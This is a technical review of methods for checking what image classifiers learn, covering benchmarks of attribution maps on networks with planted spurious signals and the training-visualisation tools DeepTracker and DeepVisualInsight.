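A map can change during training and still highlight the wrong pixels. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) therefore built datasets for which they knew which pixels a map should highlight. They collected 1,200 photographs per species of birds that are easy to confuse, such as two kinds of tern. They then gave every photograph a new label by coin toss, so the birds carried no information about the labels.

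Next, they altered part of each picture that had a positive label by blurring it, changing its brightness, shifting its hue, or adding pixel noise or a watermark. A network that ignores the alteration should be right about half the time. They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks from random weights, and 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy on test images, which a network could do only by using the alteration.

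Zhou and colleagues measured the share of the attribution that fell in the region where the alteration could appear:

share = sum of absolute attributions inside the region / sum over the whole image

For a nearly perfect network, the share should be close to 100%, whatever the size of the region. The methods tested were plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. SHAP, which estimates what each part of the image contributes when different combinations of the other parts are present, did best, but its average share was only 69% for a region covering 40% of the image. A map of random numbers would score 40%, so SHAP's score was about halfway between those of a random map and a correct one.

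The results also varied with the type of alteration. The maps often located a watermark when it was present, but did worse when the network gave a negative answer because the watermark was missing. No method reliably found the less visible alterations, which are the ones an engineer most needs help finding.

Zhou and colleagues also tracked the share during training. They expected it to rise with test accuracy, because a network that is becoming more accurate must be making more use of the alteration. The share rose most consistently for SHAP with the watermark. For other methods and alterations, the trend was mild or noisy.

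A mild trend can be correct, because the share measures where the attribution falls, not how strongly the region affects the score. A network that uses only the watermark should have a share of 100% even while still poor at detecting it. The low shares in the finished networks are harder to explain this way, and they mean that a series of maps could miss the growth of a proxy feature even if the engineer keeps every setting fixed.

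Zhou and colleagues advise developers to test their planned maps before examining a real model, by training a network that has to use a certain feature and checking whether the maps highlight that feature.

### Stable for harmless changes, different after training

Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023), in *COSE*, objected that random weights are an artificial way to change a network, and used checkpoints from real training runs instead. Their score combines two properties, which they measure with SSIM:

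- Consistency is the similarity between the maps of an image before and after a harmless change, such as a flip or a shift in contrast, that leaves the predicted class the same. For a flip, they flip the second map back before comparing.
- Sensitivity is 1 minus the similarity between two maps when the predicted class differs, either because the image has changed or because the maps come from different checkpoints.

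COSE is the harmonic mean of a method's consistency and sensitivity, so it is low if either one is low. A method with a consistency of 0.9 and a sensitivity of 0.3 scores 2 × 0.9 × 0.3 / 1.2 = 0.45, whereas their ordinary average is 0.6.

Daroya and colleagues compared seven methods on five datasets, using two convolutional architectures and two transformers, each with two kinds of pretraining. The table shows their overall scores and the ResNet-50 averages calculated from their results on the five datasets.

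| Method | All networks | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 64.7% | 58.5% |
| BlurIG (Integrated Gradients along a path of blurred images) | 63.2% | 60.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 61.3% | 54.3% |
| LIME | 60.1% | 58.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 57.9% | 53.7% |
| Guided IG (Integrated Gradients along a path that adapts to the network) | 54.7% | 50.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ (a variant that uses second derivatives) | 54.6% | 42.9% |

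Grad-CAM came first in 65% of the combinations of network and dataset. But BlurIG did better on average on ResNet-50, mainly because Grad-CAM scored only 44.0% on a dataset of 200 bird species. Daroya and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM's large highlighted areas miss the small details that separate similar birds. The ranking doesn't include plain gradients or occlusion maps, the two visualisations in Picasso.

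They also compared each checkpoint's map with the map from the end of training. The Grad-CAM and LIME maps became more similar to the final map as accuracy rose. That is a useful property in a series of maps, but any map that depends on the weights will tend to approach its final form as the weights settle, and it may still highlight the wrong region.

The SSIM scores are also uncertain because they depend on two small constants that prevent division by zero. Daroya and colleagues give these as 0.01 and 0.03. With those values, two completely uncorrelated maps with the same average and a standard deviation of 0.1 each would have a similarity of 0.03 / (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.03) = 0.6. The usual definition squares the constants, which reduces the result to 0.04, so the printed values may be a mistake. The paper reports similar findings with Pearson correlation, which has no such constants.

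For the study of proxy features, the largest gap in COSE is that its definition of sensitivity compares checkpoints only when their predicted classes differ. If an early checkpoint labels a photograph "tank" because of the treads, and a later one gives the same label because of the clouds, a method that shows this change does not score higher on COSE for it.

### When nobody mentions the proxy feature

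Unlike Zhou and colleagues, an engineer with an unfamiliar network usually doesn't know which region to look at. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied how much this matters. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared on images of children who had not reached puberty.

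To confirm that a network relied on the added signal, the researchers put the signal into images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as faulty if more than 85% of these images switched to the class associated with the signal. They counted a network as normal only if, for every signal, fewer than 10% of the images switched.

They then computed four kinds of gradient-based map for both networks and compared the maps using SSIM. The table shows some of the results for the tag.

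| Comparison | Plain gradient, hands | Guided backpropagation, hands | Plain gradient, dogs | Guided backpropagation, dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on tagged images, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Normal network on tagged images, against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Faulty against normal network on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.64 |

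When the image contained the tag, the faulty network's maps tended to highlight it (first row). The normal network's maps highlighted it too, although that network didn't use the tag (second row). For plain gradients on dogs, the normal network's maps were even closer than the faulty network's to a map of the tag alone. A bright tag is therefore weak evidence of a fault unless the engineer has a normal network for comparison. For the blurred background, the maps were unreliable even when Adebayo and colleagues knew what to look for.

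The last row represents an engineer who sees only images without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not reveal the fault. This is plausible for guided backpropagation, since the two networks' maps are similar. The plain gradient maps did differ, because 0.37 counts as weak similarity on their scale. But that difference is hard to interpret because they don't report how much the maps of two normal networks differ.

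They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier for use. Only some learned in advance about possible spurious signals. Participants saw either the predictions alone or the predictions with one type of explanation: SmoothGrad maps, a list of influential training images, or TCAV, which measures how much a class score depends on a user-defined concept.

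Participants who had no warning gave the faulty network a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with each type of explanation. The SmoothGrad group gave a normal network a median of 4, so the maps may have raised some doubt about the faulty one, though not enough for the group to reject it. With a warning, only the TCAV group rejected the faulty network, giving it a median of 2, while the SmoothGrad group still gave it a 3.

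### Information that people cannot see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that maps can contain evidence of a fault even if people fail to notice it. For each of three artificial signals, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal networks to recognise simple shapes. They then trained a separate classifier to predict from a single map which kind of network had produced it, and tested it on maps from networks not used in its training, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

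With Integrated Gradients maps, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one set of shapes and 99% to 100% on another. On the second set, it was almost perfect even for images that lacked the signal and belonged to unrelated classes. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that would alert a person.

They also found a weakness in the 2022 measurements. When they replaced the maps with pure noise, SSIM still gave similarities of 0.965 to 0.996, nearly the same as for ideal maps. A high SSIM score therefore doesn't prove that two maps contain the same information.

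However, the classifier had learned from many labelled maps of networks with the same fault, and someone has to know about a proxy feature to produce such a training set. The experiment shows that the maps often contain evidence of a fault, but it offers no practical way to find one that nobody suspects.

### Looking for the cause in the training images

A proxy feature that is missing from the test image cannot appear in a map of that image. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, address this by drawing the map on a training image instead. Their method first finds training images that affected the prediction, then locates which pixels in those images mattered.

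The method first computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, once for the test image and once for each training image, and takes the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. For a network with two weights and gradients of (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine would be (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, so an update that lowers the loss on the training image would also lower it on the test image. A negative cosine means that training on the training image would move the network away from the correct answer for the test image. The method then takes the derivative of this cosine with respect to each pixel of the training image and smooths the result with SmoothGrad.

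Bacha and George trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows after adding a red square to the training pictures of sheep. The network then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. For one such mistake, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, which did not reveal that the network relied on the square. Their own method picked out training pictures of sheep with the square, and its map highlighted the square.

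They also tested the maps numerically on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They kept the 20% of a training image's pixels that the map ranked highest, replaced the rest with the dataset's average colour and updated the model's weights once. Over 1,000 pairs of training and test images, this lowered the loss on the test image by 0.078 on average, while keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.083. The advantage was no longer statistically significant once they kept 70% of the pixels.

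In another experiment, they added a coloured patch to training images of dogs, varying the share of images with the patch from 0% to 100%. As the share rose, the network mistook ships with the patch for dogs more often, and the method's maps concentrated more on the patch. For each share, they examined the training images that most harmed the predictions for five ships.

Bacha and George knew about the patch, so they could recognise it as the right answer. They did not test whether someone without that knowledge would find it, or whether the method works for a diffuse signal such as blur. In the 2022 user study, showing people influential training images did not lead them to reject the faulty network, although the relevant regions of those images were not marked. Bacha and George's method also needs the training data, unlike Picasso, which needs only a checkpoint and a picture.

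### What the results mean for the tank classifier

These experiments support using maps to check whether a network relies on a suspected proxy feature, provided that the image contains the feature and the map is for the class associated with it. The engineer also needs to compare the map with one from a normal network, because a map can highlight a feature that the network ignores. A simpler check is to add or remove the feature and see whether the network's prediction changes, which is how Adebayo and colleagues established that their networks were faulty.

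The evidence that maps help people discover an unknown proxy feature is much weaker. Ribeiro's test with wolves and snow shows that they can, but snow is easy to see and name, and it was present in the pictures the participants examined. Neither the participants' success nor the slight drop in ratings in the 2022 study is a reason to trust a network because its maps look normal.

The weather in the tank story is a difficult case because it changes the brightness or colour of the whole picture, which makes it more like the blurred background than the hospital tag. A pure brightness detector would produce a flat saliency map, which might make a user suspicious. But a real network would probably combine brightness with other cues, and the researchers had no cloudy pictures of empty forest to compare. Picasso might have led them to doubt the network, but it would be unwise to rely on it for that.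 If someone had suspected the weather, testing the network on a few photographs of tanks in sunshine would have answered the question without a map.

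## DeepTracker: errors and weights over a whole training run

DeepTracker is a web application that shows the validation errors and weights from an entire training run, so that an engineer can see when something unusual happened, and in which classes and filters. This helps the engineer choose which picture and checkpoint to examine with an attribution map. Liu and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Microsoft Research Asia developed it over about nine months, meeting weekly with three experienced practitioners, and published it in 2018.

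The practitioners knew from experience that it helps to keep training a ResNet at the same learning rate for a while after the overall error stops falling, but they couldn't see what changed during that time. According to *Training Deep Visual Networks Beyond Loss and Accuracy* (2026), standard monitoring still relies on loss and accuracy, and accuracy can level off while the layers are still changing.

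### A terabyte of logs

In the basic setup, Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on batches of 128 images. Logging everything at each of the nearly 1.2 million iterations would have taken several petabytes. They instead logged every 1,600 iterations, or six or seven times per epoch, which produced about 750 entries and roughly a terabyte of data.

Each entry holds the weights and gradients of the convolutional and fully connected layers, and the network's prediction for each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, 50 for each of the 1,000 classes. Liu and colleagues left out activations because they would not fit on disk. ResNet-50's first layer produces 64 feature maps of 112 by 112 values, or about 803,000 activations per image. At four bytes each, storing that layer's activations for all the validation images would take 160 gigabytes per entry, or 120 terabytes for 750 entries. Without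 activations, DeepTracker can show that a filter changed, but not what it responded to before and after.

### Three views and a cube

The Validation View shows each class as a horizontal stripe whose colour gives the class's error rate at each log entry. Since 1,000 stripes don't fit on a screen, the tool first groups classes with similar histories and shows one average stripe per group. The user can open a group to see its classes, and a class to see its 50 images. Each image has a row one pixel high, green where the network was right and red where it was wrong.

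The Layer View places charts of weight statistics, such as the mean and standard deviation, beside a diagram of the network. The user can move from large modules to single layers to single filters. At the lowest level, the colour can show the cosine similarity between a filter's weights in consecutive entries. This measures changes in the filter's pattern and ignores changes in its strength, so a filter whose weights go from (1, 2) to (0.5, 1) appears unchanged.

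The Correlation View is a grid with a row for each layer and a column for each class. It covers only the iterations at which a class behaved abnormally, and marks the filters that changed most then. To save space, the tool draws one line for each group of filters in a layer that always appear together. If it marks filters 1 to 10 at one iteration and 6 to 15 at another, it draws three lines, for filters 1 to 5, 6 to 10 and 11 to 15.

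Each view combines two of three dimensions: time, classes and layers. The tool can therefore draw the views as three faces of a cube, with errors on top, weights at the front and the correlation grid on the right. Neighbouring faces share an axis, so a user who sees errors in a class on the top face can follow its line over the edge to the grid, find the filters marked there, and follow their row to the front to see how their weights changed over time. The slanted faces distort the charts, so the tool also has a flat layout.

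### How DeepTracker finds abnormal iterations

The practitioners wanted to find moments when many images of one class changed together. DeepTracker records each image's history as a series of ones (correct) and zeros (wrong), and the user chooses a window of *k* validations. An image counts as a flip if its result was the same at the previous *k* validations and is different now. Going from correct to wrong counts, and so does going from wrong to correct. The class's score is the number of its images that flip, so if 30 of its 50 validation images flip together, that iteration scores 30. (The paper's wording could also mean that the score counts the images that stayed the same, but then the calmest iterations would score highest.)

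A mirror rule counts an image if its result changes and then stays the same for the next *k* validations. The table applies both rules to the fifth of eight validations, with *k* = 3.

| Results | Backward rule | Forward rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 1 1 1 **0** 1 0 1 | Flip | – |
| 0 1 0 0 **1** 1 1 1 | – | Flip |
| 0 0 0 0 **1** 1 1 1 | Flip | Flip |

The network's classification of the first image was stable until something disturbed it. Its classification of the second fluctuated before becoming consistently correct, and its classification of the third switched directly from one stable state to the other.

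The score can show changes that don't appear in error rates. If 15 images go from correct to wrong and 15 others go from wrong to correct, the class scores 30 but its error rate stays the same. Even if all 30 went from correct to wrong, the class's error rate would rise by 60 percentage points but the overall error rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

Users set the rule's window and its threshold for an abnormal score by hand, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the results are sensitive to both. If each image had an independent 5% chance of flipping at any validation, a class would score 10 or more about once in 6,300 validations. Across 1,000 classes and 750 validations, about 120 such scores would occur by chance, but a score of 30 would practically never occur.

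Liu and colleagues don't report a chance level or whether the same classes flip in a second run. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) checks both for a related measure, the number of times each training image goes from correct to wrong. On CIFAR-10, the counts from runs with different random seeds had an average correlation of 89%. With the gradients shuffled to make the updates random, an image went wrong at most twice, and usually less than once. The instability of single images is therefore largely repeatable. But these counts cover the whole run, so they don't show whether sudden flips across a class are repeatable too.

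### Which classes the network learned, and when

The case studies come from a run in which the batch size (1,024 images) and the learning rate were both eight times those of the basic setup. The timeline still shows 1.2 million iterations, which would be over 900 epochs at that batch size. Each iteration on the timeline probably represents 128 images, so 1,600 of them would be 200 actual updates.

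Sorting the classes into four groups showed large differences in how the network learned them. It recognised the easiest classes after a few iterations, while the hardest had high error rates throughout training. Most of the improvement later in training came from the classes in between. The practitioners suggested dropping the easy classes from training early and spending the time saved on the middle ones.

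Dropping a whole class would be risky. For an image of any other class, the loss gradient at the easy class's logit is that class's predicted probability, which is always positive, so each update would lower the logit and no image would raise it. Dropping only the easy images would be safer, because the class's harder images would stay in the training set. Toneva and colleagues removed a large share of the rarely forgotten images from CIFAR-10 in this way and still got competitive accuracy.

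The run had four stages, and the learning rate was cut to a tenth from each stage to the next. The overall error dropped suddenly at the start and end of the second stage, as the practitioners expected, but they had assumed that the error for a single class falls steadily. In a class of mushrooms, nearly all the images flipped within one logging interval, and most were more reliably correct afterwards. The first cut in the learning rate may have caused that flip, but similar jumps occurred in many classes at other times.

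Abnormal iterations were most common in the first stage, when the learning rate was highest, and many coincided with three brief peaks in the overall error. The practitioners concluded that the initial learning rate was slightly too high. That is plausible, but large steps cause more flips in any run, and the practitioners did not compare this run with one at a lower rate.

The network misclassified a few mushroom images throughout training. The mushrooms it classified correctly were red and the others were white or orange, so the practitioners concluded that it relied on colour. DeepTracker can thus suggest a proxy feature that nobody had suspected, but red mushrooms may also differ from white ones in shape or background. Recolouring a few of the photographs would have tested whether the network relied on colour.

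### Two filters that never changed

The second case study concerned the weights. Their standard deviation fell slowly in every layer, as the practitioners expected. Their average soon became negative in every layer except the last. This looked strange at first, but the practitioners reasoned that negative weights, combined with ReLU, help to filter out unimportant features. They could not explain why the last layer's average stayed positive. They also noticed that two of the 64 filters in the first layer had not changed during the entire run.

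The practitioners suspected "dying ReLU", in which a unit outputs zero for almost every image, so no gradient reaches its filter. They blamed the high initial learning rate, which they had increased by the same factor as the batch size, following a common rule. *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (2017) combines this rule with a warmup, a period of lower learning rates at the start of training, but the practitioners had not used one. Chen and colleagues also associate weights that stop changing early with an excessive learning rate.

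The log is not enough to fully confirm this explanation, because DeepTracker did not save the learned shifts that ResNet-50 adds to each unit's normalised output before ReLU. A very negative shift can keep a unit's output at zero whatever its filter weights are.

The practitioners confirmed that the two filters were useless by setting their weights to zero, which did not affect performance. Doing the same to other, randomly picked filters in that layer caused a few thousand more errors on the validation images. This is the best-supported finding in the paper, because the practitioners tested it with an intervention and a comparison. They then removed the two filters from the network to save time and memory.

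### Filters that changed when a class flipped

In the third case study, the practitioners marked the 100 filters that changed most at each abnormal iteration. Marked filters in the early layers tended to be associated with many classes, and those in deeper layers with only a few. One group in the first layer was associated with many classes whose images often had large areas of blue sky or ocean, and a deeper group with three classes whose images showed objects in bushes.

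The most specific example involved the class "gong". Two filters were among those that changed most at two of this class's abnormal iterations, but not at the abnormal iterations of any other class. Both iterations fell in a period when the network, usually poor at recognising gongs, did relatively well. The practitioners guessed that the two filters strongly affected this class. When they switched the filters off, neither the accuracy for gongs nor the overall accuracy changed.

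Liu and colleagues attribute this to the redundancy of ResNets, citing *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016). Each block of layers in a ResNet adds its output to its input, so the input still reaches the next block if one is deleted. Veit and colleagues deleted single blocks from ResNets with 110 and 200 layers, and most deletions made no noticeable difference, whereas deleting any layer from a VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance.

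ResNet-50 is shallower and seems to be less redundant. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, reset single blocks of ResNets trained on ImageNet to their random starting weights. On average, this raised the error from 31.7% to 32.4% for ResNet-152 and from 34.7% to 38.5% for ResNet-50. Redundancy could still explain why two filters made no difference, since they are a much smaller part of the network than a block. But the filters may also have had little to do with gongs.

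The practitioners also appear to have used the finished network for the test. If so, the test came too late, because the network no longer classified gongs well by then. Filters that helped in the middle of training may have had no effect by the end.

For another set of filters, which kept changing late in training, the paper reports only that switching them off did not affect overall performance. An unchanged overall score can hide a large effect on a few classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, switched off a unit that responded to beds in a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of places. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy for "youth hostel" fell by 23 percentage points and for "bedroom" by 15.

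### Why a large change need not be the cause

DeepTracker always marks the filters that changed most, so it marks some at every abnormal iteration even if no particular filter was responsible. Some filters will be marked more than once by chance. If the tool marked 100 of ResNet-50's roughly 26,500 convolutional filters at random each time, two abnormal iterations would share at least one filter 31% of the time. Filters that change a lot throughout training will recur more often than random ones. The gong result is less likely to be a coincidence because it involved two filters from the same layer, but the practitioners had many classes in which to find such a pattern.

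A filter can also change a lot without affecting the loss. *LCA* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2019) estimates each weight's contribution to the change in loss by multiplying the weight's movement by its gradient. Suppose one weight moves by 0.5 where its gradient is 0.01, and another moves by −0.02 where its gradient is 5. The first raises the loss by 0.005. The second lowers it by 0.1, which is 20 times the effect from a movement 25 times smaller. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that in a small fully connected network trained on MNIST, the distance a layer's weights had moved did not clearly indicate how much the network depended on that movement.

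DeepTracker's log is too sparse for the calculation in *LCA*, because gradients change between log entries and DeepTracker has none for those updates. Even from one iteration to the next, the simple product of gradient and weight change overstated the total fall in loss almost thirteenfold for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, and Lan and colleagues had to compute extra gradients between updates to correct it. If a filter changed and images' classifications flipped within the same interval, DeepTracker also can't show which happened first.

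The order matters because the flip might have caused the filter to change. If the model suddenly misclassifies many images of a class, their loss is high, and the next training images like them produce large gradients. Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, describe how this can happen to images that share a strong feature. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, one update made "plane" more likely for all images with a blue sky, and the next made it less likely. The loss on planes with sky and the loss on other images with sky moved in opposite directions. These swings grew until the overall loss spiked.

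This could also explain the three error peaks and the first-layer filters associated with blue backgrounds. The filters may have changed because the network was alternating between two ways of using the colour blue, and the decisive weights may have been elsewhere. Rosenfeld and Risteski mostly used the whole training set for each update. They saw similar patterns with ordinary batches but did not study ImageNet.

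A better test would adapt Zhang and colleagues' method, which can use weights from later checkpoints as well as the random starting weights. An engineer would take the checkpoint after a flip, restore the suspected filters' weights from before it, and run the class's 50 validation images again. If most of the images returned to their earlier results, and restoring the same number of randomly chosen filters did not have this effect, the suspected filters would be at least part of the cause. If the results did not change, the suspected filters could still be involved, because other filters might have compensated for them.

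The associations between filters and classes also need a baseline. Lan and colleagues found that learning in all layers of a small network often peaked at the same iteration. To rule out coincidence, they shifted each layer's record at random by up to two iterations, and the average number of shared peaks fell from 9.4 to 0.4. One could run a similar test with DeepTracker by moving a class's abnormal iterations to random times in the same stage of training and counting how often the same filters recur.

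### What practitioners thought of the tool

All three practitioners praised DeepTracker for letting users explore such a large log level by level. Two said the views of errors and weights helped them greatly, and two especially liked the cube. The practitioners were hardly neutral, since they had helped to design the tool, so Liu and colleagues also presented it to about 20 machine-learning and visualisation experts at a workshop. They then interviewed another twelve experts, who were using convolutional networks to improve image search, and let them try DeepTracker. These twelve quickly understood the views and asked to use the tool on their own data.

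Liu and colleagues did not give users set tasks, measure how quickly or accurately users found problems, or compare DeepTracker with TensorBoard or plain error curves. They say the cube in particular needs a strict user study. They also acknowledge a gap between finding patterns and making training faster. The practitioners could not explain some of the patterns they found, including the filters that kept changing late in training.

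The experts' requests reflect the same limits. Two wanted to see the wrong label an image had received, which could have shown what the network mistook the white mushrooms for. Another asked for a log of every iteration around an abnormal one. Users also wanted to see the data during training so they could stop a bad run early.

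## DeepVisualInsight: moving maps of the decision regions

DeepTracker can show that the network's prediction for a photograph changed, but not whether the photograph was already close to the border between two classes, or which other images the network treated as similar. That information is in the representations, which DeepTracker does not save. *DeepVisualInsight* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) turns the representations into an animated map with one frame per epoch. Each image is a dot, and the coloured region around it shows which class the network predicts there. During training, the dots move and the regions change shape.

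### Why maps made separately can jump

This kind of map needs a projection, which reduces each image's representation, here 512 numbers, to two coordinates. Rauber and colleagues had already used projections in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks* (2016) and found meaningful clusters in an image classifier's representations. Two popular projection methods, t-SNE and UMAP, are designed to keep each image close to its nearest neighbours and give much less weight to long distances.

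t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) converts the distances between representations into probabilities using a bell curve, so close pairs get high values and distant pairs almost none. It does the same for the dots on the plane, using a curve with heavier tails, and moves the dots until the two sets of probabilities match as well as possible.

UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) works in a similar way. Yang and Dong (2024), in *Neural Surveillance*, give the similarity of image j to image i as

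p(j|i) = exp(−(d − ρ) / σ)

where d is the distance between the two representations, ρ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour, and σ adjusts the scale. If the nearest neighbour is at distance 2 and another image is at distance 3, with σ = 1, their similarities are 1 and 0.37. From the other image's side the similarity might be 0.5, and UMAP combines the two values into 0.37 + 0.5 − 0.37 × 0.5, about 0.68.

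On the plane, the similarity of two dots at distance r is 1 / (1 + r²) in the simplest setting. UMAP moves the dots to lower a cost that it adds up over pairs:

p ln(p / q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

Here p is the similarity between the representations and q is the similarity on the plane. For the pair above, moving the dots from a distance of 3 to 1 lowers the loss from about 1 to 0.07. For a pair with p near zero, the loss falls as the dots move apart.

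The loss depends only on distances within the map, so mirroring or rotating the map doesn't change it. A dot at (3, 1) can therefore reappear at (−3, 1) in the next frame even if the network has not changed. Both methods also involve random choices, and the arrangement of well-separated clusters hardly affects the loss. Separate fits could therefore put the cats beside the dogs at one epoch and beside the trucks at the next, and a viewer can't tell such jumps from changes caused by learning.

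Several methods line up the frames. *NeuroMapper* (2022), an undergraduate thesis, uses Aligned UMAP, which fits the maps for different epochs so that they match. *Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks* (2019) combines the hidden representations from the whole run in one evolving graph. *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour* (2020) uses a linear projection that slowly turns the cloud of points to show it from every side. None of these methods colours the plane between the points.

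### How DeepVisualInsight draws a frame

DeepVisualInsight trains one autoencoder, a pair of small neural networks, for each epoch. The encoder takes the 512 numbers that the classifier computes just before its output layer and reduces them to two coordinates. The decoder turns any two coordinates back into 512 numbers. To colour a point on the plane, the tool decodes it, runs the result through the classifier's output layer from that epoch, and uses the colour of the highest-scoring class. Each dot is a picture, coloured by its label, so a red "cat" dot in the brown "dog" region is a picture labelled "cat" that the network classifies as a dog.

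The tool marks borders in white. It rescales the logits at each point so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, and paints the point white if the top two then differ by at most 0.1. For example, logits of 6, 5.7 and −4 become 1, 0.97 and 0, so the point is white. If the third logit is 5 instead, the rescaled values are 1, 0.7 and 0, and the point gets a class colour, although the odds between the top two classes are the same. The width of a white border therefore does not directly measure the network's confidence.

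The plane corresponds to a curved sheet in a space of 512 dimensions, and the colours describe the classifier only on that sheet. The border nearest to a dot on the map may not be the border nearest to the image's representation. Yang and colleagues list four properties that a map should have to limit such distortions:

- **Neighbours:** an image's 15 nearest neighbours among the representations should also be its 15 nearest on the plane.
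- **Distance to boundaries:** the same should hold for the nearest points on the borders between classes.
- **Reconstruction:** encoding a representation and decoding the result should give back nearly the same 512 numbers.
- **Continuity in time:** an image that keeps its neighbours from one epoch to the next should stay in nearly the same place on the map.

The second property needs examples of points on the borders, and few training images lie exactly there. DeepVisualInsight makes them by mixing two images that the network assigns to different classes:

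mixed image = λ × image 1 + (1 − λ) × image 2

With λ = 0.35, a pixel of 0.2 in a picture of a cat and 0.8 in a picture of a dog becomes 0.59. The tool looks for a suitable λ by binary search. If the network still clearly classifies the mixture as a dog at λ = 0.2, the tool tries a larger share of cat. It keeps λ below 0.4 so that the mixture still resembles a real image, and stops if it finds no border within its search budget. It is more likely to choose pairs of classes that have few border images so far and for which earlier attempts succeeded. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images it makes 5,000 border images, or about 111 on average for each of the 45 pairs of classes.

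Training the autoencoder then means lowering a weighted sum of three losses:

total = 1.0 × UMAP loss + 1.0 × reconstruction loss + 0.3 × continuity loss

The UMAP loss covers the first two properties because it is calculated on the border images as well as the training images. The reconstruction loss gives extra weight to those of the 512 numbers that most affect the two highest logits. If a small change in one number moves these logits by a total of three times that change, an error in that number counts four times as much as an error in a number that doesn't affect them.

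The continuity loss is

average neighbour overlap × ‖Wₜ − Wₜ₋₁‖²

where Wₜ stands for all the weights of the autoencoder at epoch t. An image that keeps 12 of its 15 neighbours since the previous epoch has an overlap of 0.8. Each autoencoder also starts from the weights of the one before it, a form of transfer learning.

### Tests on three datasets

Yang and colleagues tested DeepVisualInsight on ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. t-SNE preserved clearly more of the neighbours among the training images than DeepVisualInsight did. However, t-SNE can't place new images on an existing map, and it can't colour the regions because it can't convert points on the map back into representations. UMAP preserved neighbours and predictions about as well as DeepVisualInsight but was much worse at preserving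 distances to the borders.

On CIFAR-10, DeepVisualInsight took 793 seconds to fit one map, while UMAP took 50. Once the map was fitted, online use, which includes going back from the plane to the representations, took 0.016 seconds with DeepVisualInsight and 1,820 with UMAP. Elsewhere in the paper, Yang and colleagues give 0.002 and 16.8 seconds for what seems to be the same comparison, but by either pair of figures DeepVisualInsight is thousands of times faster. DeepView, an earlier tool that also colours the plane, could handle only about 1,000 images and took 1,305 seconds to fit them, compared with 20 for DeepVisualInsight.

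To measure continuity, they correlated each image's neighbour overlap with the distance its dot moved. A good map has a strongly negative correlation, because images that keep their neighbours should move least. The table shows the scores on the training images.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMAP with transfer learning | −0.453 | −0.581 | −0.622 |
| DeepVisualInsight without the continuity loss | −0.442 | −0.463 | −0.291 |
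| DeepVisualInsight | −0.463 | −0.609 | −0.626 |

The continuity loss made a large difference on Fashion-MNIST but a small one on CIFAR-10. DeepVisualInsight's lead over UMAP with transfer learning is small on all three training sets. On CIFAR-10, it is 0.010 for the training images and 0.050 for the test images. Yang and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary between runs. They also don't give a score for separate UMAP fits, so the table doesn't show how much either method improves on them.

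The score also doesn't measure whether the map as a whole stays still. It measures whether the right dots move most, and because it is a correlation, adding the same distance to every dot's movement leaves it unchanged.

Good results on three small datasets may not carry over to others. *Quantitative Evaluation of Time-Dependent Multidimensional Projection Techniques* (2020) tested nine older methods on ten datasets and found a trade-off between stability over time and accuracy within each frame. Dynamic t-SNE, one of the nine methods, had looked good on the single dataset used to introduce it but did worse on several others.

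### Mislabelled images and adversarial training

In their most useful example, Yang and colleagues flipped the labels of 10% of CIFAR-10's images and trained a classifier on the altered dataset. The correctly labelled images moved smoothly into the region of their class within the first few epochs, while the mislabelled ones were slower to move to the region of their assigned label. A frog labelled "truck", for instance, would stay in the frog region through the early and middle epochs and might cross into the truck region only late in training.

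It is unclear how many of the mislabelled images crossed. In the preprint, Yang and colleagues wrote that some of them were pulled across. In the published version, they dropped the word "some" and reported training accuracy of 60.4% at epoch 10, 80.8% at epoch 50 and 88.4% at epoch 200. If they counted the flipped labels as correct, a network that learned every true label and no false one would score 90%. The final accuracy is therefore compatible with any number of the mislabelled images having crossed, from none to all.

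A dot that resists isn't necessarily mislabelled, because an unusual picture with a correct label can behave the same way. Yang and colleagues don't report how many of the flipped labels a user could find with the map, or how many false alarms it would raise. A log of each training image's predicted class would show the same resistance with much less computation. But the map also shows the neighbouring images, so a user can see that the supposed truck sits among frogs, then zoom in and look at the pictures.

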